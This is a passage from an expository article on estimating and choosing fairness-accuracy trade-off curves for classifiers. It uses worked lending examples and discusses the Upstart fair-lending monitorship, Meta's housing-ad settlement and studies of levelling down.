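The bank has two simple remedies. It can divide the 5% risk among all 80 bounds, two for each of the 40 models. This widens the margin of each bound from 1.96 to about 3.2 standard errors, and the result for the example classifier becomes τ*(0.68) ≤ 0.19. Or the bank can pick a point using half of the calibration data and calculate the bounds on the other half. This makes the margins about 1.4 times as wide and gives τ*(0.68) ≤ 0.18. Both results are only slightly weaker than τ*(0.69) ≤ 0.16.

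### A guarantee for a whole frontier

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025; revised October 2026) proves a guarantee that still holds if the designer chooses a point after seeing every fitted model. Its setting differs from the bank's. The model is a linear regression that predicts a number, using the same formula for both groups. The paper measures inaccuracy by squared error and unfairness by the difference between the groups' errors, so neither measure uses approval rates.

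The designer minimizes a weighted average of the two groups' errors. Under a condition that always holds when outcomes are equally noisy in both groups, varying the weight from 0 to 1 traces the whole frontier. For each weight, there is an ideal model, which the designer could find with unlimited data, and a fitted model based on the sample. Fallah and colleagues compare the two models' true errors in both groups. With probability of nearly 1 − δ, the distance between these pairs of errors is, for all weights at once, at most

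C × the sum over both groups of [√((d + ln(8/δ))/n) + (d + ln(8/δ))/n]

where d is the number of features and n is the group's sample size. With 15 features and δ = 0.05, the bracket is 0.16 for a group of 1,000 people and 0.08 for a group of 4,000. Quadrupling the data thus halves the bound, but only if both groups grow. Extra data on one group can't make up for a shortage in the other, because at one end of the frontier the fitted model relies on the first group's data alone, and at the other end on the second group's.

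The bank couldn't use this formula to draw a band around its curve. The constant C depends on facts about the population that the bank doesn't know, such as how noisy the outcomes are and how much the best formulas for the two groups differ. The theorem also concerns the fitted models' true errors, which the bank would still have to estimate. The theorem is useful because it shows that a guarantee for the whole frontier is possible and how that guarantee improves with more data.

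### Estimation error can hurt one group more

Fallah and colleagues also found that estimation error affects the two groups unevenly. Suppose one coefficient in the fitted formula is off by 0.1. If the feature it multiplies has a typical size of 1 in one group and 2.5 in the other, predictions shift by about 0.1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. Measured by the squares of these shifts, 0.01 and 0.0625, the error is about six times as large for the second group.

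Even with equal sample sizes, the error can increase more for one group than for the other. Fallah and colleagues simulated 30 people from each group, with one group's features 2.5 times as spread out as the other's, and the average error increased more for the group with the wider spread. When they gave the groups the same spread but sampled 50 people from one and 30 from the other, the two errors increased by about the same amount.

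In any single sample, estimation error can help one group. The weighted average of the groups' errors can only get worse, because the ideal model already minimizes it, but one group's error can fall while the other's rises, and the two changes largely cancel in the average. Fallah and colleagues prove, in a simplified version of the model, that with large samples a given group gains from estimation error almost half the time. A designer who looks only at the overall loss could therefore miss a considerable shift in error from one group to the other.

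A similar result exists for logistic regression, which is closer to the bank's problem, but that result is only an approximation for large samples. A bank should therefore report the uncertainty in each group's accuracy as well as in overall accuracy.

### When group membership is missing

All the bounds on the fairness violation so far require the bank to know each person's group. Many lenders don't record race, for example, or they know it for only a few customers. If the bank knew the groups of just 50 people, 25 in each, the normal margin on the gap of 0.12 would be about 0.28, which would make the estimate almost useless.

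The bank could instead train a model to guess people's groups from their features, but wrong guesses bias the estimated gap in approval rates. Suppose the groups are equally large and 10% of the guesses are wrong in each, regardless of the bank's decision. Of the people the model assigns to group 1, 90% then belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2, so their approval rate is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.548. The rate for people assigned to group 2 is 0.452, so the gap appears to be 0.096 instead of 0.12. If the guesses are wrong more often for approved people than for refused ones, the estimated gap can be too large or too small.

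Taufiq and colleagues combine the two kinds of data:

1. On the large sample without recorded groups, calculate an interval for the gap between the guessed groups.
2. On the small sample with recorded groups, calculate the gap twice, once with the true groups and once with the guessed ones. Use the bootstrap to get an interval for the difference.
3. Add the two intervals. If each has 95% confidence, the sum has at least 90%.

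The second interval can be narrow even with few people, because both gaps come from the same sample. For example, if the guesses are all correct, the difference between the gaps is zero in every redrawn sample.

Tests of the correction on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA used 50 examples whose group was known and 2,000 or 2,500 whose group was unknown. When the model guessed fewer than 90% of the groups correctly, intervals based on the guesses alone missed many of the results calculated with the true groups. The corrected intervals contained those results but were wider. When the model guessed 90% correctly, the uncorrected intervals contained most of the results.

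I would be cautious about relying on only 50 people.

If 90% of the guesses are correct, the correction would depend on about five wrong ones, and the bootstrap isn't guaranteed to be accurate in such a small sample. The method also assumes that the people with recorded groups are typical of the rest. If customers who disclose their race differ from those who don't, the correction will be inaccurate.

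### When outcomes are known only for approved applicants

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. It can still measure the demographic parity gap for everyone, because the gap doesn't depend on repayment, but it can measure accuracy only for people who received loans. Suppose past lenders approved 1,200 of the 2,000 people in the calibration data, and a new classifier is right about 75% of these 1,200. Its accuracy over all 2,000 could be anywhere from 45%, if it is wrong about the other 800, to 85%, if it is right about them all. That range is far wider than the two-point margin for sampling error, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow it.

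Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that the bank can still sometimes compare two rules. They measure each group's error rate and the demographic parity gap, and ask whether another rule could improve on the current one. A missing outcome affects both rules equally when they make the same decision, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the rules disagree, the worst case for the new rule is that the current rule's decision is correct.

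Suppose a new rule reverses the current decision for 100 of the 1,000 people in group 1 whose outcomes are known, and is right about 70 of them, which adds 40 correct decisions. It also reverses the decision for 30 people whose outcomes are unknown. Even if the current rule was right about all 30, the new rule makes ten more correct decisions, a gain of one percentage point. If it also gains in group 2 and doesn't widen the gap in approval rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

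Liu and colleagues prove that this worst case is the only one that needs checking. If no rule beats the current one when every missing outcome agrees with the current decision, the data are consistent with the current rule being on the frontier. Otherwise, they can construct a single rule that lowers both groups' error rates by a guaranteed amount without widening the gap. The result requires some known outcomes of both kinds, repaid and defaulted, for practically every combination of features. A bank has no such outcomes for a type of applicant it has always refused.

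To estimate the frontier itself, Liu and colleagues add stronger assumptions. Among people with the same recorded features, whether the bank observes a person's outcome must be unrelated to that outcome and to the person's group, and everyone must have some chance of approval. The bank can then give more weight to outcomes from the kinds of applicants it rarely approved. If it approved a quarter of the applicants with certain features, each known outcome among them counts four times. The first assumption would hold if past approvals depended only on the recorded features and chance. It could fail if loan officers relied on interviews or documents that the bank didn't record, because approved applicants might then be better risks than refused applicants with the same recorded features.

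Under these assumptions, Liu and colleagues also develop a large-sample test for a less discriminatory alternative, which they define as a rule that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the current rule, and better in at least one of these respects. The null hypothesis is that no such rule exists, so with little data, a failure to reject it is weak evidence that the current rule can't be improved. Their October 2026 draft is preliminary, and they are still developing the software and a statistical test that doesn't require assumptions about who was approved.

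## Choosing the requirement from the curve

Suppose the bank in Population 1 has estimated its curve well and knows that cutting its demographic parity gap from 0.25 to 0.10 would lower accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, and that eliminating the gap would lower accuracy by another 0.80 points. It still has to decide whether either reduction is worth the loss. That depends on how bad it is when one group gets fewer loans and how bad it is to refuse someone who would have repaid, and the bank can't determine either from its loan records.

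Fallah and colleagues treat choosing a point on the frontier as a value judgment. In their setup, a designer minimizes a weighted average of two groups' errors. If 90% of people belong to one group, giving its errors a weight of 0.9 counts every person equally. A designer who worries that the larger group will overshadow the smaller one might weight the groups equally, so that each person in the smaller group counts nine times as much as each person in the larger one. Both choices lead to points on the frontier, and more data wouldn't show which is right.

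### Rules for picking a point

One rule is to fix an accuracy floor and take the smallest violation achievable at that floor. Taufiq and colleagues built their method around this rule. The user picks a floor after training, and the method returns a range of violations for it. The bank has to judge how much accuracy it needs, which is easiest when there is an outside reason for the floor, such as losing money below 70%. The drawback is that a small disagreement about the floor can change the result a lot. In Population 1, raising the floor from 71% to 71.25% increases the gap from 0.14 to 0.25.

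The bank can instead set a ceiling on the violation and read the resulting accuracy loss off the curve. To set the ceiling, it has to judge how large a difference between groups is tolerable. A law or a public promise may already have settled that. But the loss could be small or large, and if the bank keeps the ceiling regardless, it is back to using a fixed standard. A ceiling also gives the bank no reason to reduce the violation further, even when doing so would barely lower accuracy. With a ceiling of 0.25, the bank in Population 1 would already comply and could ignore a further reduction of 0.05 that would lower its accuracy by only 0.05 points.

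A third possibility is to agree on the most accuracy the bank would give up for a further small cut in the gap, and stop when the accuracy lost per cut reaches that limit. A limit of 0.05 means 0.05 percentage points of accuracy for each 0.01 of gap. With 10,000 applicants split equally between the groups, taking 0.01 off the gap moves 25 loans from group 1 to group 2. At this limit, the bank accepts up to five additional wrong decisions to do that, or one for every five loans moved. A board of directors could sensibly debate whether that is too many.

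Here is what the three rules give in the two populations:

| Rule | Gap in Population 1 | Accuracy lost | Gap in Population 2 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.10 on the gap | 0.10 | 0.45 points | 0.10 | 4.8 points |
| Accuracy floor of 70% | 0 | 1.25 points | 0.33 | 1.67 points |
| Price of 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.31 points | 0.50 | 0.42 points |

The floor is the strictest of the three rules in Population 1, but the ceiling is the strictest in Population 2. So a campaigner who wants small gaps can't know which rule to support without knowing something about the data. For the bank in Population 2, the requirement ranges from 0.10 to 0.50 depending on the rule. Whether the bank should be allowed a limit as loose as 0.50 is a moral question that can't be settled from the table.

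If the bank is willing to give up the same amount of accuracy for each unit of reduction in the gap, it values a cut from 0.60 to 0.59 exactly as much as a cut from 0.05 to 0.04. Many people would care more about the larger gap. The bank could instead accept a greater loss of accuracy per unit when the gap is larger. If the most it will accept per unit is 0.4 times the current gap, the bank in Population 1 still stops at a gap of 0.125, but the bank in Population 2 continues to 0.29 and loses 2.2 points of accuracy.

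### Why the bend is a poor guide

It is tempting to avoid the judgment by stopping at the bend of the curve, where it turns from steep to nearly flat. The trouble is that the bend depends on how someone draws the graph. Suppose the bank plots Population 1's curve on a square graph and picks the point where the line slopes at 45 degrees:

| Accuracy axis | Gap axis | Gap at the 45-degree point |
|---|---|---|
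| 70% to 71.25% | 0 to 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 70% to 71.25% | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 70% to 72% | 0 to 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 65% to 75% | 0 to 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same data. On a square graph, the curve slopes at 45 degrees where the accuracy lost per unit reduction in the gap equals the length of the accuracy axis divided by the length of the gap axis. In the second row, this is 0.0125/0.25 = 0.05. Choosing the bend therefore means accepting a rate of trading accuracy for a smaller gap that depends on the axis lengths, which the plotting software may have set.

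Other definitions of the bend also have problems. One is the point furthest from a straight line between the two ends of the curve. Stretching the axes doesn't move this point, but plotting less of the curve does. For Population 1, it is at a gap of 0.125 if the bank plots the curve down to zero, and at 0.175 if the bank plots it only down to 0.10. Another definition is the point of sharpest curvature. In both populations that is the starting point, so the bank would change nothing.

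### Asking the people affected

The bank could also show a few points on the curve to people its decisions affect and let them choose. It would need to describe each point in numbers of people, because few applicants would know which slope they prefer. In Population 1, reducing the gap from 0.25 to 0.10 changes 750 of 10,000 decisions. The bank refuses 375 people in group 1 whom it would have approved, approves 375 in group 2 whom it would have refused, and makes 45 more wrong decisions overall.

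This is appealing because the people who live with the result have a say in it. But the bank still makes several judgments when it sets up the exercise. If four-fifths of the panel come from group 1, a majority vote may just protect group 1's loans. If the options are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the panel can't choose 0.05. The bank also has to decide whether depositors, who bear some of the risk of bad loans, count as affected.

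### A procedure

Whichever rule the bank prefers, the order of its steps matters, because each choice it leaves until late gives it a chance to pick the answer it wanted.

1. **Choose the measure of unfairness.** A bank that first looks at its curve on every measure can pick the one on which it looks best.
2. **Fix the selection rule and the confidence level before anyone sees the curve.** In Population 2 the three rules give 0.10, 0.33 and 0.50, so a bank that sees them all can choose its requirement by choosing its rule.
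3. **Estimate the curve, with its uncertainty.** The model class should contain only classifiers that the bank could lawfully use.
4. **Apply the rule.** If the result seems unacceptable, the bank can change the rule, but it should write down that it did so after seeing the curve.
5. **Add a margin for sampling error.**
6. **Confirm the chosen model on fresh data** that played no part in training it or choosing it.
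7. **Record the reasons,** including which points the bank rejected and who made the decision.
8. **Set a date for estimating the curve again.** Applicants and economic conditions change, and new features may make a smaller gap achievable at the same accuracy.

Although the decision in Step 2 comes before the curve is estimated, the curve is still useful if the decision is a rule that depends on the loss of accuracy. For example, the bank could adopt a ceiling of 0.10 unless this lowers accuracy by more than 2 points, in which case it takes the smallest gap that a 2-point loss allows. This rule gives a ceiling of 0.10 in Population 1 and 0.30 in Population 2.

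The bank also has to decide how many records to collect from each group. Fallah and colleagues studied this for their linear regression model. If the groups are similar, the designer should collect more data on the group whose errors it weights more heavily and whose features vary more. If the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, and the designer has no other information about those features, it should collect similar numbers of records from each. Otherwise the fitted model can deviate from the balance the designer intended.

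### How large the margin should be

Suppose the requirement is a gap of at most 0.10. The bank tests its chosen model on 1,000 new people from each group and approves 53% of one and 47% of the other, a gap of 0.06. The standard error of the gap is 0.0223, so the upper bound at 97.5% confidence, the level used above for a single model's gap, is 0.06 + 1.96 × 0.0223 = 0.104. Because this bound is above 0.10, the test doesn't establish that the model meets the requirement.

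At 95% confidence, the multiplier is 1.645, the upper bound is 0.097, and the bank passes. The confidence level belongs in step 2 because changing it can change the result for the same model.

To pass at 97.5% confidence, the bank needs a measured gap of at most 0.056. If the true gap were also 0.056, the bank would fail about half the time by chance, so it should aim for a smaller true gap. The table shows the true gap it would need to pass nine times out of ten, and how much accuracy it would lose in Population 1.

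| People tested per group | Largest measured gap that passes | True gap to aim for | Accuracy lost in Population 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.99 points |
| 4,000 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.69 points |
| 10,000 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.60 points |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 points |

When the test has 1,000 people per group, more than half of the accuracy the bank gives up is due to the test's small size. Testing more people may cost the bank less than giving up that accuracy on every future applicant.

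The margin also depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator who had to show that the gap was above 0.10, at the same confidence level and with the same amount of data, would need a measured gap of more than 0.144. If the measured gap were between 0.056 and 0.144, neither the bank nor the regulator could prove its case. A requirement that doesn't assign the burden of proof is therefore incomplete, at least for small samples.

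### Less discriminatory alternatives

The search for a less discriminatory alternative, the last step in a US disparate-impact case, is a legal version of this comparison. The alternative is a model with a smaller violation than the lender's current model and about the same accuracy. If the current model lies above the curve, the model class contains such an alternative. If it lies on the curve, every fairer model in the class is less accurate, and the dispute is about how much accuracy an alternative can lose and still serve the lender's purpose.

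Accepting a small loss of accuracy can shrink the gap considerably, because these curves are steep near their most accurate point. If a court accepted a loss of half a percentage point from the most accurate rule, the gap would fall from 0.25 to 0.09 in Population 1 and from 0.67 to 0.48 in Population 2. If the court accepted no loss, neither bank would have to change anything.

These figures are based on separate cut-offs for each group, which a US lender generally can't use. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) explains that, with limited exceptions, the credit laws prohibit using a protected trait, or a close proxy for one, as a variable in a credit model. To narrow the gap lawfully, a lender usually has to change the model's other variables or its settings, so the gap would fall by less than these figures show.

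This also limits a test that Wilms and Heitz propose. They point out that searching within one type of model can't settle whether an alternative exists, since a different type might do better. Their frontier covers all possible rules, and estimating it requires only the distribution of probabilities in each group. If a lender's model lies on the frontier, no fairer model can perform equally well. But if it falls short, the better rule might use group membership directly, so the plaintiff would still have to find a better rule that is lawful.

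As of 2022, according to Relman Colfax, neither agencies nor courts had set a concrete threshold for the tolerance. Under the official commentary on the main credit regulation, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. Some courts required an "equally effective" alternative, a phrase that the federal housing department had deliberately left out of its 2013 rule.

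Since then, federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate-impact enforcement, so federal regulators may no longer interpret the credit laws as they did in 2022. But private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims in employment cases, and how well an alternative must perform still matters as much in practice. The best public record of an attempt to answer that question concerns a company called Upstart.

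### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart runs a lending platform that uses machine learning and unusual data, including borrowers' education, to approve and price consumer loans. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that the education data could disadvantage communities of color. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the monitor would look for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". That clause doesn't define how much predictiveness a model could lose and still meet the condition.

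The monitor looked for alternatives if a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and the difference was statistically significant. Black applicants met both conditions, so the monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and model settings. It scored the results with Upstart's own error metric, whose details are confidential but for which lower scores are better.

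To decide how much worse an alternative could be, the monitor measured the current model's error on five different parts of the data. The standard error of the average was 10 points. If Upstart tested the same model on similar new data, there would be about a 68% chance that its average error would land within 10 points of the original figure. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative within 10 points should be good enough too. Two candidates stood out:

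| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | better for Black and Hispanic applicants | better still, and at least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | up 3.7% | up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | down 3.6% | down 12.2% |
| Monitor's view | would probably have recommended it | would not recommend it |

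The business estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. The monitor recommended neither model, because Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, but it did recommend that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

The monitor set an accuracy floor 10 points below the current model's performance and chose the fairest model that met it. Upstart objected to how the monitor had derived the floor. When Upstart considers replacing a model, it tests the old and new versions on the same data at least 15 times and looks at the difference between them. This comparison is much more sensitive because when part of the data contains unusually unpredictable borrowers, both models do badly on it, and the effect cancels out of the difference. A difference of 4.8 points could therefore be real even though each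 model's own error is uncertain by 10 points.

The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In one experiment, it trained a simplified version of the current model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the first quarter of 2019, and it was lower on two of the five parts of the later data. This result is only suggestive, because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so information from the test period had leaked into the alternative.

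Upstart seems right about the statistics. The standard error measures how precisely someone has tested a model, and has no particular connection to how much accuracy a lender needs. The monitor estimated that using 15 parts instead of five would shrink the interval to about 5 points, although it thought this was probably too narrow. Model 2 would then barely qualify. By the same logic, a lender with very little data would have to accept a much worse alternative than an otherwise identical lender with a lot of data.

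But Upstart's own standard has a bigger problem, because insisting on equal performance amounts to setting the accuracy floor at the top of the curve. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, warns that a lender that does this will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model. The developers have already optimized the current model for the performance metric, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse.

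The parties never resolved the disagreement. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever the ratio falls below 0.90, but it declined to adopt the tolerance, arguing that its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible.

The reports also describe a more promising source for the number. Some lenders keep using a model until its performance on newer data has dropped by more than, say, 5%, and they apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. A lender that accepts a loss of that size before rebuilding a model can hardly claim that the same loss is intolerable when an alternative would reduce a disparity. A floor set this way reflects the lender's own practice and doesn't change with the size of the test.

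Outsiders can't check whether Model 2 offered a good trade-off. The public report gives the losses in accuracy and profit but omits the approval ratios as commercially sensitive, so readers can't calculate how much disparity the model would have removed for each added point of error.

### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

The settlement between the US government and Meta, the owner of Facebook, is an example of ceilings set by negotiation. An advertiser on Facebook chooses which users are eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithms choose which of those users see it. The government alleged that these algorithms skewed the audience for housing ads by sex and race. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a system to reduce the skew.

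The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) set no numerical limit. It required Meta to report test results to the government every month while developing the system, and gave the two sides until December 2022 to agree on targets. If they failed, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year. They reached final agreement in January 2023, after a short extension, so both sides had seen about six months of results before committing to a number.

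The targets limit a quantity called variance, which differs from variance in the usual statistical sense. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain it with an example in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Suppose men and women each account for half of all the ads recently seen by the eligible audience. If men get 40% of the views of a particular housing ad and women get 60%, the variance is half the sum of the two differences, (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10. To restore the even split, 10% of the views would have to move from women to men.

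A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sets out the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit. These are the targets for ads with more than 1,000 views:

| Limit on variance | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% of ads | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
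| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

When ads with as few as 300 views were included, the targets were a little lower. Nobody would derive targets of 84.5% or 57.5% from a theory of fairness. These figures, the gradual tightening and the looser targets for race all suggest that the parties based the targets on what Meta's system could achieve. But the letter contains no explanation of the targets and no discussion of what the reductions would cost Meta or its advertisers. So this is a case of setting a limit after seeing the data, but there is no sign that anyone drew a trade-off curve.

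The limits are also looser than they look. In the example with men and women, a variance of 10% means that men see the ad two-thirds as often as women, which would fail the four-fifths rule. A variance of 5% gives a ratio of 0.82, which would pass. The limit is even looser for small groups. If a racial group accounts for 15% of the eligible audience's views, it can get as little as 5% of an ad's views, a third of its share, and the ad would still be within the 10% limit. By December 2023, 19% of the larger ads could exceed that limit for race by any amount.

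Meta had to report its results every four months to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, for a term ending on June 27, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five reviews by the end of 2024. But as Imana and colleagues point out, the reviewer received no information about what Meta gave up to meet the ceiling, so it could check only whether Meta met it.

Imana and colleagues investigated the system's drawbacks from outside Meta by buying ads. They ran the same real-world ads in pairs, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced variance, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so a given budget showed the housing ad to fewer different people. The terms permit this because they count views instead of people and allow Meta to reduce variance by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most.

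Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, which splits an advertiser's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. Meta's system had therefore met its ceiling but was far from the best achievable trade-off. They conclude that its higher cost came from how Meta built it.

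## What goes wrong when a limit is set without the curve

A developer can meet a limit wastefully, as Meta did, or by treating everybody worse. The limit can also be impossible to meet, or so lenient that it changes nothing.

### Limits that are too strict

Suppose the bank in Population 2 needs 70% accuracy to stay in business. The smallest demographic parity gap it can achieve at that accuracy is 0.33, so if a regulator also demands a gap of at most 0.10, no classifier can meet both requirements. The curve would show this immediately. Without it, a developer whose model fails the test will probably raise λ and train again, and a large enough penalty pushes training toward giving everyone the same decision.

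Taufiq and colleagues make a similar argument with two imaginary crime datasets. Crime rates are the same in every racial group in the first dataset, while historical factors have left one group with a much higher rate in the second. They argue that demanding both a fairness violation below 10% and good accuracy on both datasets is impractical. Although the example is hypothetical, the conflict between a limit and an accuracy floor follows directly from the definition of the curve. The drift toward identical decisions is also mostly a theoretical prediction.

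A strict limit can harm a model that already meets a looser one. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used Fairlearn's tool to set group-specific cut-offs in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm loans. On the MEPS health survey, all three models had demographic parity gaps between 0.07 and 0.09 before any adjustment, within the conventional limit of 0.1. Aiming for exact parity lowered their accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points. Some of this loss arose because the tool also switched from the usual cut-off to maximizing balanced accuracy (here, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases), a change Narla didn't test separately.

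A very small group can make a reasonable-looking limit impractical. When there are several groups, the gap is usually the highest rate minus the lowest, and Narla's COMPAS test set contained just one Native American defendant. The rate of positive predictions in a group of one is either 0% or 100%. A model could therefore meet a limit of 0.10 only if the other groups' rates were all at most 10% or all at least 90%, which means predicting nearly the same thing for everybody. The three adjusted models had gaps of 0.57 to 0.71 across all groups, and 0.16 to 0.20 across groups of at least 30 people.

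### Limits that are too loose

A loose limit lets a developer ignore improvements that would cost almost nothing. The best-known evidence that such improvements exist comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programs that can help only a limited number of people or places:

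| Setting | What the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people for mental health outreach, because they may return to jail | white and non-white |
| San José, California | apartment buildings to inspect for serious safety violations | higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | students who are old for their grade, and others |
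| DonorsChoose, a US school charity | 1,000 classroom projects that may go unfunded | poorer and richer schools |

The first three came from work with government agencies. The fourth used public data and an imagined program.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured performance by precision, the share of selected cases that truly needed help. They measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of cases in need that the program reaches, so equal recall is the same as equal opportunity. Their procedure imitated real use:

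1. Train many models on past data.
2. On a later period, pick a good model and find group-specific cut-offs that equalize recall while keeping the number of selected cases fixed.
3. Retrain the model with the newer data and test it, with the adjusted selection, on the period after that.
4. Repeat for other periods.

Before adjustment, recall for the favored group was between 50% and 250% higher than for the other. The adjustment changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. In the Kansas program, one point is five people out of 500. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant (the p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84), but a test with few time periods can easily miss a small loss, so the size of the change is better evidence than the p-values. If these programs had assumed that fairness would greatly reduce precision and set a loose limit, they would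 have kept large disparities for almost no gain in precision. Picking the fairest unadjusted model wouldn't have been enough in Kansas, because all of them had a significant disparity.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that having few places helped. When a program selects only the people with the highest scores, many of those just above and below the cut-off are in real need, so swapping some of them does little harm. The researchers expected larger losses in programs that select more people and in settings where the features predict much worse for one group.

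Later work supports this only in part. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) measured the precision lost to fairness on six datasets while varying the share of people selected from 1% to 100%. On four of them, including Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, the loss was highest when few people were selected, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The loss was close to zero at very low selection rates only if the model was good and far more people qualified than the program could select.

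A fairness requirement can also reduce accuracy very little because the model is weak. When Goethals and colleagues added noise to everyone's features in Adult, the model got worse and the loss from fairness shrank. In three of the four policy settings, the models were only about twice as precise as choosing at random, which may partly explain why the loss from fairness was so small there.

Off-the-shelf methods often do much worse than the methods in the policy experiments. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks. Performance fell in 42% to 66% of cases, depending on the metric. Fairness improved in only 46% of cases, and both fairness and performance got worse in 25%. These results don't refute Rodolfa and colleagues, because a different method might have reached the same gap with a smaller loss.

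In Narla's results on a dataset of law students, the tool cut the demographic parity gap from about 0.33 to about 0.01 for all three models. Gradient boosting lost 15.9 points of accuracy and logistic regression lost 14.8, but a random forest lost only 1.0. The switch to balanced accuracy may account for much of the difference. Still, a school that had tried only gradient boosting would have concluded that parity required a very large loss of accuracy, and might have set a far looser limit than it needed.

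A fairness method can also do harm that the curve doesn't show. In one experiment in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023), two methods cut the violation from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But across models that differed only in the random seed used to start training, the methods made scores vary less for about half the people and much more for the rest. An applicant in the second group might reasonably object that the decision depended on a random number.

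### Meeting a limit by making people worse off

The bank in Population 1 can reach exact parity in several ways:

| Cut-offs for groups 1 and 2 | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (no requirement) | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.25 | 71.25% |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 68.75% |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 | 68.75% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 70% |

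Cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.5 take loans away from a quarter of group 1 and give nothing to group 2, which philosophers call levelling down. On a graph of accuracy against the gap, this policy sits at the same point as the policy with cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.3, which takes loans from nobody and approves many more people in group 2. The curve shows that both are wasteful, because parity is possible at 70% accuracy, but seeing who gains and who loses requires each group's approval rate.

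Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why fairness methods tend to hurt the better-off group. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates but doesn't specify the rate, so approving the same share of both groups satisfies it, whether that share is 0%, 100% or anything in between. Developers then choose the most accurate option, which usually means reversing borderline decisions in both groups, for example by setting a cut-off of 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other.

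This can be indefensible in medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a lung cancer model that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can flag more Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains after the hospital has done this as far as it reasonably can, it would have to flag fewer white patients to close the gap. More of their cancers would then go undetected, and no Black patient would benefit.

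To see what standard tools do, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran slightly modified example code from Fairlearn on Adult, and sample code from AI Fairness 360 on German Credit. In both cases, the gap between the sexes narrowed because the better-off sex did worse and the other did better. A user wouldn't have noticed the loss, because the usual report gives only the gap. However, the runs didn't show that the loss was avoidable.

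Sometimes the losses are unavoidable. A university with a fixed number of places can't admit more people from one group without admitting fewer from another. Goethals and colleagues prove that when resources are fixed, doing the best possible for the worst-off group leads to equality between groups. The objection to levelling down is therefore strongest where one group's gain doesn't depend on another's loss.

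The results were worse for image models in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022), which tested a range of existing fairness methods on 13 CelebA labels, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Every method lowered accuracy for the group the model already served worse, and the other group lost accuracy too.

Their explanation is that a large network makes hardly any errors on its training images for either group, so a penalty for unequal errors has almost nothing to correct. The gap in error rates appears only on new images, where the network generalizes better for one group than for the other. Any change that makes the network worse overall can still narrow this gap, because random guessing gives both groups the same error rate.

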